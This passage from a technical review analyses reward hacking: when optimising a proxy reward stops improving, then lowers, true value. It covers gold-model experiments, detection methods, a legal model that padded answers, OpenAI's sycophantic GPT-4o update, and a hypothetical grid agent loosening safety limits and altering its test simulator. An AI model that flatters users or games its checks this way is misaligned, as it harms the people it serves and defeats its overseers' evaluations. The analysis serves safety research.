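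Diminishing returns are the most natural way to meet the first condition. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if the value gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Suppose two attributes x and y can add up to at most 0, and value is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). A system told to maximise x starts with x = −1 and y = 1, where value is −2.5. As x increases, value rises to −2 when both are 0, falls back to −2.5 when x = 1, and reaches about −1,024 when x = 10. If y could not fall below −3, value would not fall below about −8. If people valued each attribute at the same constant rate, so that value was x + y, trading y for x would not reduce value.

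By this standard, the loss in the recommender example is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the theorem's conditions, but because the attributes are squared, pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The system therefore stops at zero, and true value never falls below 14.14.

In practice, the most important assumption is that every attribute competes for the same resources. Many things people value do compete with a given goal, but some support it. If a factory needs healthy workers, protecting their health helps increase output, even if the goal doesn't include health. If a more capable optimiser could replace the workers, protecting their health would no longer serve the goal and would again compete with output for resources.

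A second limitation concerns goals that mention every attribute but are still too simple. Cross and colleagues report that Neth, who reviewed the result in 2026 and found it insightful, raised this objection. They find conditions under which catastrophic proxies exist even though they depend on every attribute.

They also ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out catastrophe, meaning a fall to the lowest value available. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and training guarantees only that the proxy and human values disagree on at most a fraction β of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a proxy can meet this guarantee and still be catastrophic once β allows one mistaken state, because it only has to give the worst state the top score. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also mark down every one of those, so the guarantee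 can be looser and still rule out catastrophe.

One of their illustrations is a railway junction with two switches and four settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A proxy that scores the other three settings correctly but gives the collision the highest score is catastrophic. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so even an allowed error rate of one in a million would permit such a proxy. This is a worst-case result about which proxies pass the test. A single error placed at random would usually affect a setting other than the worst one, and often wouldn't give that setting the highest score.

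*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves, from five axioms, that an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out. It then argues that the number of aspects grows combinatorially with the number of tools the agent has, while evaluation costs grow at most linearly, so the share that evaluators cover falls towards zero as tools are added. For example, ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool could cover every pair in the first case but only about a tenth in the second.

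The problem is more serious the more combinations affect quality separately, but most pairs of tools may never interact in a way anyone cares about. The result also concerns neglect, which doesn't necessarily cross the threshold into harm. An agent that spends too little effort on one aspect of its work can still leave people better off than they would be without the agent.

### Changing the goal along the way

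In the recommender example, the original goal is good until all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose that people keep updating the goal as the system pursues it.

Updating the goal does not by itself guarantee safety. In the worst case, the system could destroy a huge amount of an attribute omitted from its goal, for a negligible gain, before anyone reacted, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps it raise one in its goal.

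Under that assumption, the goal should mention whichever attributes currently give the most value per unit of resource. Near the present state, any increase in the proxy then increases true value. People have to revise the goal before the system leaves that neighbourhood, so the system must change the world slowly enough for them to do so. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement initially offer seven times as much value per unit of attention as diversity and well-being. The advantage disappears at 5, where the person should stop the system or change its goal.

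Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that its goal leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. If the goal is also updated in stages, and at each stage mentions only the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, the process converges on the best feasible state.

These guarantees require the person to know a lot. Someone who can rank every attribute by its marginal value already knows most of what the original goal failed to express, and protecting unmentioned attributes is hard when nobody has a list of them. The guarantees also require that the system not obstruct the updates. The proposal is most convincing where people can see an unanticipated decline, such as a loss of diversity in what a recommender shows, in time to react.

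Karwowski and colleagues sketch a related procedure that uses their stopping rule. When the rule says to stop, the developer obtains a better estimate of the true reward, which reduces the angle, and training continues towards the new estimate. If the estimates converge on the true reward, the procedure ends at the best policy. The procedure uses expensive human judgement only where the remaining uncertainty could change the direction of training.

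The right goal can also differ between people. Gans considers users who judge answers by several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but weigh them differently. If training concentrates a model on the best answer for one set of weights, users with other weights may do worse than they would with a system that kept a wide range of candidate answers and chose among them afterwards. The comparison favours the second system because Gans assumes that it always finds the best candidate. But it shows that one proxy can pass its turning point for some users while still improving answers for others.

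### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

The amount of optimisation would not matter if a proxy had no turning point on any path. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when such a proxy is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite order. If the proxy and true reward are unhackable, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, whatever route training takes.

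Some simplifications pass this test when the agent cannot randomise. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which offsets the loss if the kitchen is left dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

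Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank the two robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment of the kind they study. If an agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies as the true reward does or be indifferent between all of them. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Two linear functions that never strictly disagree about any pair of nearby points must increase in the same direction, unless one of them is constant. In the terms of Karwowski and colleagues, a proxy at any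 angle above zero to the true reward is hackable.

Excluding bad policies doesn't help much. The result still holds if the agent chooses only among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only among nearly deterministic ones. It fails if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. In that case, some informative unhackable proxy always exists as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. A neural network stored in a computer has finitely many settings, but they are so numerous and so close together that this exception provides little reassurance.

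The definition is too strict to locate a threshold, since it puts angles of 1 degree and 80 degrees in the same category. Marklund and colleagues add that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. In the three-answer example with a weight of 0.62, the pair is hackable because the proxy wrongly ranks the third answer above the second, yet unlimited optimisation ends at the best answer.

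Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. A complicated behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward makes a pair of reward functions hackable, but it poses no danger because training is unlikely to find it. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change. Simple behaviours with the same mismatch are more worrying. Training may find them early, when the proxy seems trustworthy, and then move on to behaviours with higher proxy reward and lower true reward. The researchers suggest weighting each pair of misranked policies by how likely training is to encounter it, which would bring the definition closer to describing a turning point.

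A more lenient standard requires only that the fully optimised policy do no worse than the base policy, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward function corrected by its method meets this standard. This guarantee removes the break-even point, but true value may still peak and then fall part of the way back to its starting level.

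### Accuracy on average

Developers often learn a reward from data instead of writing it by hand. They usually judge it by its average error on examples like its training data, and a small enough average error can guarantee a good result. In the three-answer example, a learned reward can rank the third answer above the first only if its errors on those two answers add up to at least 0.5. The base policy produces the third answer 2 per cent of the time, so the average error must then be at least 0.01. Ranking the second answer above the first would take an even larger average error. Unlimited optimisation therefore ends at the best answer if the average error is below 0.01.

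The guarantee weakens as the bad answer becomes rarer. If the base policy produced the third answer once in a million times, the average error would have to be below 0.0000005. No fixed standard of accuracy is strict enough for every base policy, because a large error on a rare enough answer hardly affects the average. Real language models can produce very many improbable answers, so their developers cannot realistically reach the required accuracy.

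Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers cannot safely optimise them without limit. They recommend using such a reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. Developers would then test the behaviour that optimisation produced rather than the reward's average error.

### What a better specification has to change

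Two repairs to Gans's original proxy show why "more accurate" is too vague a target. The first repair corrects the scores of the two common answers, which make up 98 per cent of what the base policy writes. The proxy gap between them is 0.14, but at a weight of 0.6 their true difference implies a gap of 0.18. The repair therefore lowers the second answer's score from 0.48 to 0.44. The break-even point stays at λ ≈ 121, but the turning point falls from about 29 to about 24 because the model uses up the easy improvement sooner. The highest true value rises slightly, from 0.862 to 0.866.

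The second repair lowers only the rare third answer's score, from 0.64 to 0.61, which is enough to remove both thresholds.

For exponential reweighting, the covariance between proxy and true value gives an exact test of whether a revised proxy has a later turning point. It does if the covariance, calculated under the policies that the revised proxy itself produces, stays positive up to and including the old turning point. The first repair fails this test even though it improves the proxy, so a later turning point is not the only improvement worth seeking. A developer who can stop at the right moment would accept an earlier turning point if the peak in true value were higher.

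The same reasoning applies to omitted attributes. If the recommender's goal also mentioned diversity, optimisation would end with three attributes at about 5.8 and well-being at 0. The total would be 17.3, above the starting value of 16, so the completed process would no longer leave people worse off. The system would still pass a turning point, however, if it approached this end state with some well-being remaining. Adding an attribute to the goal would change nothing if the system had no reason to sacrifice it.

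A goal specification raises the thresholds for harm when it lowers the scores of bad behaviours that the optimiser would otherwise reach. More preference data helps to the extent that it covers those behaviours. They depend on the optimiser as well as the goal, so giving a system new tools or more freedom to act can lower a threshold even if its goal stays the same.

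## Measuring the turning point in language models

The thresholds depend on the optimiser as well as the goal, so a developer has to measure them on a particular model trained towards a particular proxy. The main obstacle is the cost of human judgements. To plot how true value changes with optimisation, people must judge many answers at many levels of optimisation, and neighbouring levels often differ so little that telling them apart would take thousands of judgements. Researchers have therefore mostly used a substitute for human judges.

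### The gold-model experiment

In 2022, Gao and colleagues designed the experiment that much later work copies. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. Researchers call this kind of stand-in for human judgement a gold model. A language model wrote pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They optimised a policy against each small model and plotted how the policy's score from that model (the proxy score) and its score from the gold model changed with KL divergence from the base policy.

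The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for the gold score under each method:

Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain is relative to the base policy, so it is zero at d = 0. The constant α sets how much optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects the proxy's mistakes on answers unlike its training examples.

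The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried either fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

Over-optimisation was weaker with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same across sizes while β shrank. The formula puts the turning point at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a small reduction in β can push it much further out. If α/β is 2.5, for example, the turning point is at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and cutting β by an eighth moves it to about 41.

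More preference data also helped, though α and β followed a less clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work and reports the same rise and fall across training methods and model sizes. The pattern appears even in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs with no separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. The survey also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These beat simpler reward models on validation tests, but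 the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when a policy optimises against them.

### From the turning point to the break-even point

The two formulas also imply where the break-even point is. For best-of-n, the slope of the gain is α − 2βd, which is zero at the turning point, d = α/2β. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far from the base policy. Since KL is d², the KL at the break-even point is 4 times the KL at the turning point.

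For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β. The second distance is e times the first, so the KL at the break-even point is e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the turning point.

Both constants cancel out of these ratios, so the ratios are the same for good and bad proxies. The same algebra gives the share of the peak gain that remains at any other KL.

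| KL as a multiple of the turning point's | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

The curves are flat near the top. Stopping at half or double the optimal KL loses at most 17 per cent of the peak gain, and for the same factor of error, stopping too early loses less than stopping too late. If the formulas hold, a developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of the turning point.

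The break-even ratios are much less trustworthy, because they mostly come from extrapolating the fits beyond the data. The best-of-n experiment ended at about 10 nats, so it could have reached a break-even point only for a proxy whose turning point came before 2.5 nats. If the turning point is at 6 nats, or about 1,100 draws, the formula would put the break-even point at 24 nats, or about 72 billion draws, which is more than anyone will run to check the prediction.

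The ratios also depend on the choice of formula. Gao and colleagues tried fitting the reinforcement learning curves with d(α − βd^γ), and the best fits had a small γ. For this family the ratio is (1 + γ)^(2/γ), which equals 4 at γ = 1 and approaches e² as γ shrinks to zero. Curves that look almost the same around the peak can therefore have different break-even points. In the three-answer example, the ratio is only 1.8. A developer who found the turning point there and assumed that break-even was four times as far away could go far enough past break-even to do serious harm while believing they had not yet reached it.

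Developers often collect new judgements and retrain the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances add up, k rounds of equal length give a gain of d(α − β log d + β log k). The turning point then comes at k times the d and k² times the KL that it would with a single round, so ten rounds would allow a hundred times as much KL. This formula also needs caution, because Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. According to Wang and colleagues, retraining slowed over-optimisation in later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but each round helped less than the one before.

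### Finding the threshold from paired scores

A developer who has both proxy and true scores for a sample of answers can find the turning point without a formula for the curve. Khalaf and colleagues use such pairs to find what they call the hacking threshold, the setting of the selection method (such as n in best-of-n) at which the turning point occurs.

They replace each proxy score with its percentile u, the same rank that gives the best-of-n KL formula, so the curve follows from the average true reward at each percentile. In their worked example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and scaled to have a maximum of 1. The best answers are at about the 92nd percentile, and those at the very top are worthless. The average true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to

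n ÷ ((n + 12)(n + 13))

It rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, then falls back to 0.19 at n = 156. The KL at the break-even point is about 2.5 times the KL at the turning point, again well below 4 times.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes of curve, in which true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. In their analysis, the shape depends on whether true reward increases or decreases with the proxy percentile at the bottom and top of the range. If it decreases at the top, drawing more answers eventually lowers true reward.

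They also state a theorem that the best-of-n curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. Suppose that answers are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles and between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and bad everywhere else. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50, 0.94 at n = 5,000 and 0.37 at n = 100,000, so the curve turns three times. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold if true reward rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases, as in their example.

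Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

average over the base policy's answers of: true reward × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for percentiles above e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of answers. At n = 10, good answers in about the top tenth raise the slope, and good answers below that lower it. More draws help as long as the top group outweighs the rest. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles, calculates this average for different values of n and uses a standard root-finding method to search for the n at which it is zero.

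If the curve turns more than once, the search may stop at the wrong turn or at a low point. It is safer to use the same paired scores to calculate the average true reward at every n being considered, which takes little extra work and shows the whole curve.

Khalaf and colleagues tested their approach with AlpacaRM as the gold model and small proxies trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its preferences, some with 25 per cent label noise. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. With others, it fell from the start, so the best choice was the base policy. The researchers also tried a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but gives those with higher proxy scores a greater chance. When they set the strength of this weighting correctly, the method reached the peak without the later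 decline, even at a large n.

HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The threshold is only as accurate as those scores, and it may change if the prompts differ from those in the calibration sample.

### How the KL budget should grow with the data

HedgeTune works with a fixed proxy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much further a developer can optimise after training the proxy on more preference data.

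In their theoretical model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K is the general one that Mroueh proved, and it holds because a policy close to the base policy cannot favour the best answers very strongly. The limit from M holds because the developer has information only about the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which only about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so even a perfect ranking of the compared answers could not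 achieve much more than the formula allows.

The researchers also show how to come close to this limit. Suppose the developer compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the resulting proxy can achieve a gain of roughly σ√(2 × min(K, ln(p√(2M)))), and the upper limit is at most about 1.4 times this guaranteed gain. The same formulas apply to noisy preferences, although getting close to them may take more data.

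In practice, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of M. Suppose σ is 1 and p is 0.01. With 1,000 comparisons, the data becomes the limiting factor at 3.0 nats, and the largest possible gain is 2.5. With a million comparisons, these figures rise to 9.9 nats and 4.4. A thousand times as much data therefore justifies about 7 more nats of optimisation and raises the largest possible gain by 80 per cent.

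The rule is less restrictive for best-of-n than it sounds, because KL grows with the logarithm of n. Ten times as many comparisons justify ten times as many draws under the upper limit, or about three times as many under the construction.

The theory concerns the point where further optimisation stops helping, which is not necessarily where it starts to hurt. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so optimising beyond the recommended budget brings no further gain but does no harm on average. A real reward model is an imperfect estimate, and its errors can make true reward fall as optimisation continues. The fraction p is also unknown for a real system, so the formula describes how a budget should grow but can't give its starting value.

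Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted effect of training data. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had submitted to a public chatbot-comparison site. They paired these answers to make 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score it achieved at any n up to 8,192.

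This peak rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M and 80.3 per cent for a line in √M. The formula accounted for 98.9 per cent for the middle-sized proxy and 97.2 per cent for the largest. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95 or 96 per cent. Replacing best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the same answers made little difference.

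These results are strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence that they follow the square root of ln M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy had noisy labels. The two fits are close because ln M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root rises almost linearly with it. The square root did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

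The fits also concern the height of the peak, but the advice about budgets concerns its position. Aouad and colleagues fitted no law for how the best n changes as M grows, so the advice still rests mainly on the theory. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and adding more comparisons per prompt might have a different effect. They left using human preferences and training a policy to future work.

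### A legal model that stopped answering

Reinforcement learning can go wrong much faster than the smooth curves suggest if the proxy omits the task itself. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but gave no credit for correct answers. They tested the model on 320 new questions before and after training.

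| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Missing answers account for the whole decline. The instructions told the model to put its answer at the end, and the software cut off every response at 256 tokens. The reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so the model used all the available tokens and usually did not reach the answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not determine whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The improvement among the answers it did give is based on only about 35 responses, so it could easily be due to chance.

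Whether this counts as harm depends on how a missing answer counts towards the true score. Measured by the share of correct answers, training did enormous damage. Sahoo and Shenk's "true reward" gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Calculated from the figures in the table, this reward fell only slightly, from about 0.10 before training to 0.04 afterwards. A lawyer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer the second measure, though the model wasn't withholding answers out of caution.

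Accuracy fell early in training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. The model had started at chance, and no checkpoint showed an initial improvement, so the turning point was probably at or near zero optimisation. This was a single run, and some of the movement between checkpoints may be noise.

The KL logged at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. This is probably an average per token, because with a total KL that small, the probability of any outcome could have changed by at most about 6 percentage points. A developer who compared the figure with the curves of Gao and colleagues, which use the KL of whole answers, would think the model had hardly changed.

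### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A deployed system can pass its break-even point even when the developer's tests look good. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

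The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company presented this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Before release, OpenAI's model did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to go ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving acceptably, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring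 the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI withdrew the update, in effect judging it worse than the model it had replaced, so the update was beyond the break-even point measured from that model. OpenAI's account doesn't show where the turning point was, because the company changed the proxy as well as optimising it, and published no KL figure or intermediate results. A smaller weight on user ratings might have improved the model, or the ratings might have done harm at any weight.

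The user trial was a poor check on this change. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so a model trained to please users would do well. The reward and the trial also mostly captured immediate reactions. In its first statement on the episode, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Flattery that pleases someone today may harm them over several months, and a short trial would miss this even if the ratings were honest.

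### What a gold model cannot show

Testing the GPT-4o update with a gold model might also have failed to reveal the problem. If the gold model had been trained on the same quick ratings, it would also have rated flattering answers higher, and its score might have kept rising.

The main limitation of the design is that it measures the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the further gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves out this second source of over-optimisation. They mention an earlier experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand by choosing between video clips, and it learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball.

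One of their examples shows the second gap. They gave a model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected an answer using best-of-n with a small proxy. At n = 10 the selected answer was a sponge, which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. At n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, which is wrong, but the gold score was higher, at 0.55.

Errors like this probably make the turning point appear later in gold-model experiments than it really is. A proxy trained on the gold model's choices learns some of the gold model's mistakes. Optimisation then produces more answers that exploit those mistakes, and the gold model scores them as improvements. Gao and colleagues warn that results may not transfer, because reward models tend to resemble one another. The turning point could instead appear too early if the gold model wrongly penalised good but unusual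 answers.

The experiments also involve systems too weak to manipulate their evaluators deliberately. Gao and colleagues think more capable systems might do so, and that the curves could then change abruptly. A smooth curve measured on a weak model is therefore little reassurance about a model that can recognise and exploit its evaluator.

Gold models are still useful for comparing methods. Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million test answers with theirs, which would be impractical with human raters. If one reward model reaches its turning point much later than another when measured with several gold models, that is decent evidence that the first is more robust, even if neither measured turning point is exactly right.

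### Noticing the turn without true scores

A developer who can't measure true value throughout training can still look for signs that it has begun to fall. The proxy score normally rises both before and after that point, so the evidence has to come from something that optimising the proxy doesn't also improve as a side effect.

Sahoo and Shenk learned this from a measure they had designed to detect over-optimisation. It combined citations, jargon and length, the same features that made up the reward. After training, almost every response scored close to the maximum, so the measure could no longer separate good responses from bad. The share of responses that contained an answer was a much better warning sign. It fell from 90 to 11 per cent, and was easy to calculate without legal knowledge.

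*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar case from a system in commercial use, where the optimiser revised a written prompt instead of a model's parameters. One revision raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects had not changed. Comparing the two measures exposed the problem, although neither captured everything the developer wanted.

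Where no simple check exists, people can compare answers from two stages of the same run. Consecutive checkpoints are usually too similar, so the current model should be compared with the one that had half its KL. Under both formulas fitted by Gao and colleagues, the newer model starts to score lower on average when its KL is about 1.4 times that of the turning point. By then, it has lost no more than 3 per cent of the peak gain from optimisation. The difference must grow before people can detect it reliably, because 400 comparisons measure a win rate only to within about 5 percentage points. A clear loss for the newer model would still show that training had gone too far, without requiring a numerical measure of true value.

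The judges must be able to see the failures that the proxy encourages. People comparing single answers would have caught the legal model immediately, but might have preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o. Detecting the sycophancy required people who knew the intended behaviour, looked at whole conversations, and could block a release when their impressions conflicted with the scores. OpenAI has since said that it will give such impressions more weight and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch.

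Comparing scores from several reward models can also give warning of over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues substantially reduced over-optimisation in experiments by combining several reward models, which suggests that each model has some errors of its own. If the policy's score rises on the reward model used in training but falls on others, the policy is probably exploiting one of those errors. A score that rises on all the models is weaker evidence of real improvement, because models trained on the same judgements can share a mistake. The extra models are most informative when they come from different data and different judges, and when the developer doesn't use them in training or to choose between checkpoints, since either use would make them part of the proxy.

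## Whether nearly every goal has a catastrophe point

Experiments on language models can find a turning point for one model and one proxy, but they can't show whether nearly every goal has a catastrophe point. Kovarik and colleagues note that nobody should test a claim about human extinction directly. Gathering even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which would raise the risk if the risk is real. The case for and against the claim therefore rests mostly on argument and mathematical models.

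### The argument in four steps

Kovarik and colleagues set out a representative argument for the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction:

1. Any realistic attempt to specify human values will be imperfect. Concepts such as "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics, and therefore hard to capture formally.
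2. A misspecified goal gives a system reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment to survive. People would also object to many changes that they could survive, which might give the system a reason to kill them first.
4. Restrictions on what the system can do will fail if it is powerful enough, because the real world offers many ways around them.

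They do not endorse the conclusion. They simply assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and leave open whether anyone could build one.

The third step is the hardest to dispute, since people can live only in a narrow range of conditions. The weakest point is the inference that an imperfect goal will be fatal. The argument includes only two ways to prevent harm, a perfect goal and restrictions on the system's actions. It omits goals that are imperfect but good enough, such as the proxy with a weight of 0.62 on true value in the three-answer example. To show that nearly every goal is fatal, someone would have to work out how accurate a goal must be and why people can't make one that accurate.

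### How much a safe goal has to convey

Marklund and colleagues try to do this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measuring accuracy in bits of information. Their theorem covers consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Deontological objectives score the agent's actions instead, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

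In the main example, a utility company deploys a coding agent to maintain the software that manages an energy grid. An outcome is the whole sequence of requests, data and logs that the agent observes, and the true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sets a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

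Suppose the proxy rewards the agent for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can cut outages by loosening the limits and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. The company now risks a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw these two tricks could forbid them, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

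Two reference values define what counts as catastrophic here:

- Contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy that someone chooses without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes.
- Primordial value is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward function that contains no such information.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot instead maximises a reward that an untrained network computes from its camera images, it will rearrange the world into whatever the network scores highly. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which can lie anywhere from slightly above the primordial value up to the contemporary value.

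The theorem also uses attainability, which is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. If performance reaches the safety threshold, then

information in the proxy ≥ D ÷ (highest attainability of any outcome)

where a is the safety threshold, b is the primordial term, and

D = a × log₂(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

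The primordial term is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under this uninformed optimisation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, respectively. The information is the minimum number of bits about the true reward that the designer must convey.

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a primordial term of 0.01, D is 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, a safe proxy must carry at least 2.33 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

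### Why the requirement multiplies

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple special case in which there are infinitely many outcomes, each either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. To match the figures above, suppose that each outcome has a 1 per cent chance of being safe and a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. Suppose also that 90 per cent of policies lead to safe outcomes. The contemporary value is then 0.9 and the primordial value is 0.01. Since no reward is negative, the primordial value can serve as the primordial term.

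The agent chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. If the designer tells it about only one safe outcome, the agent will almost certainly be unable to attain it. The designer therefore has to supply a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one the agent can attain.

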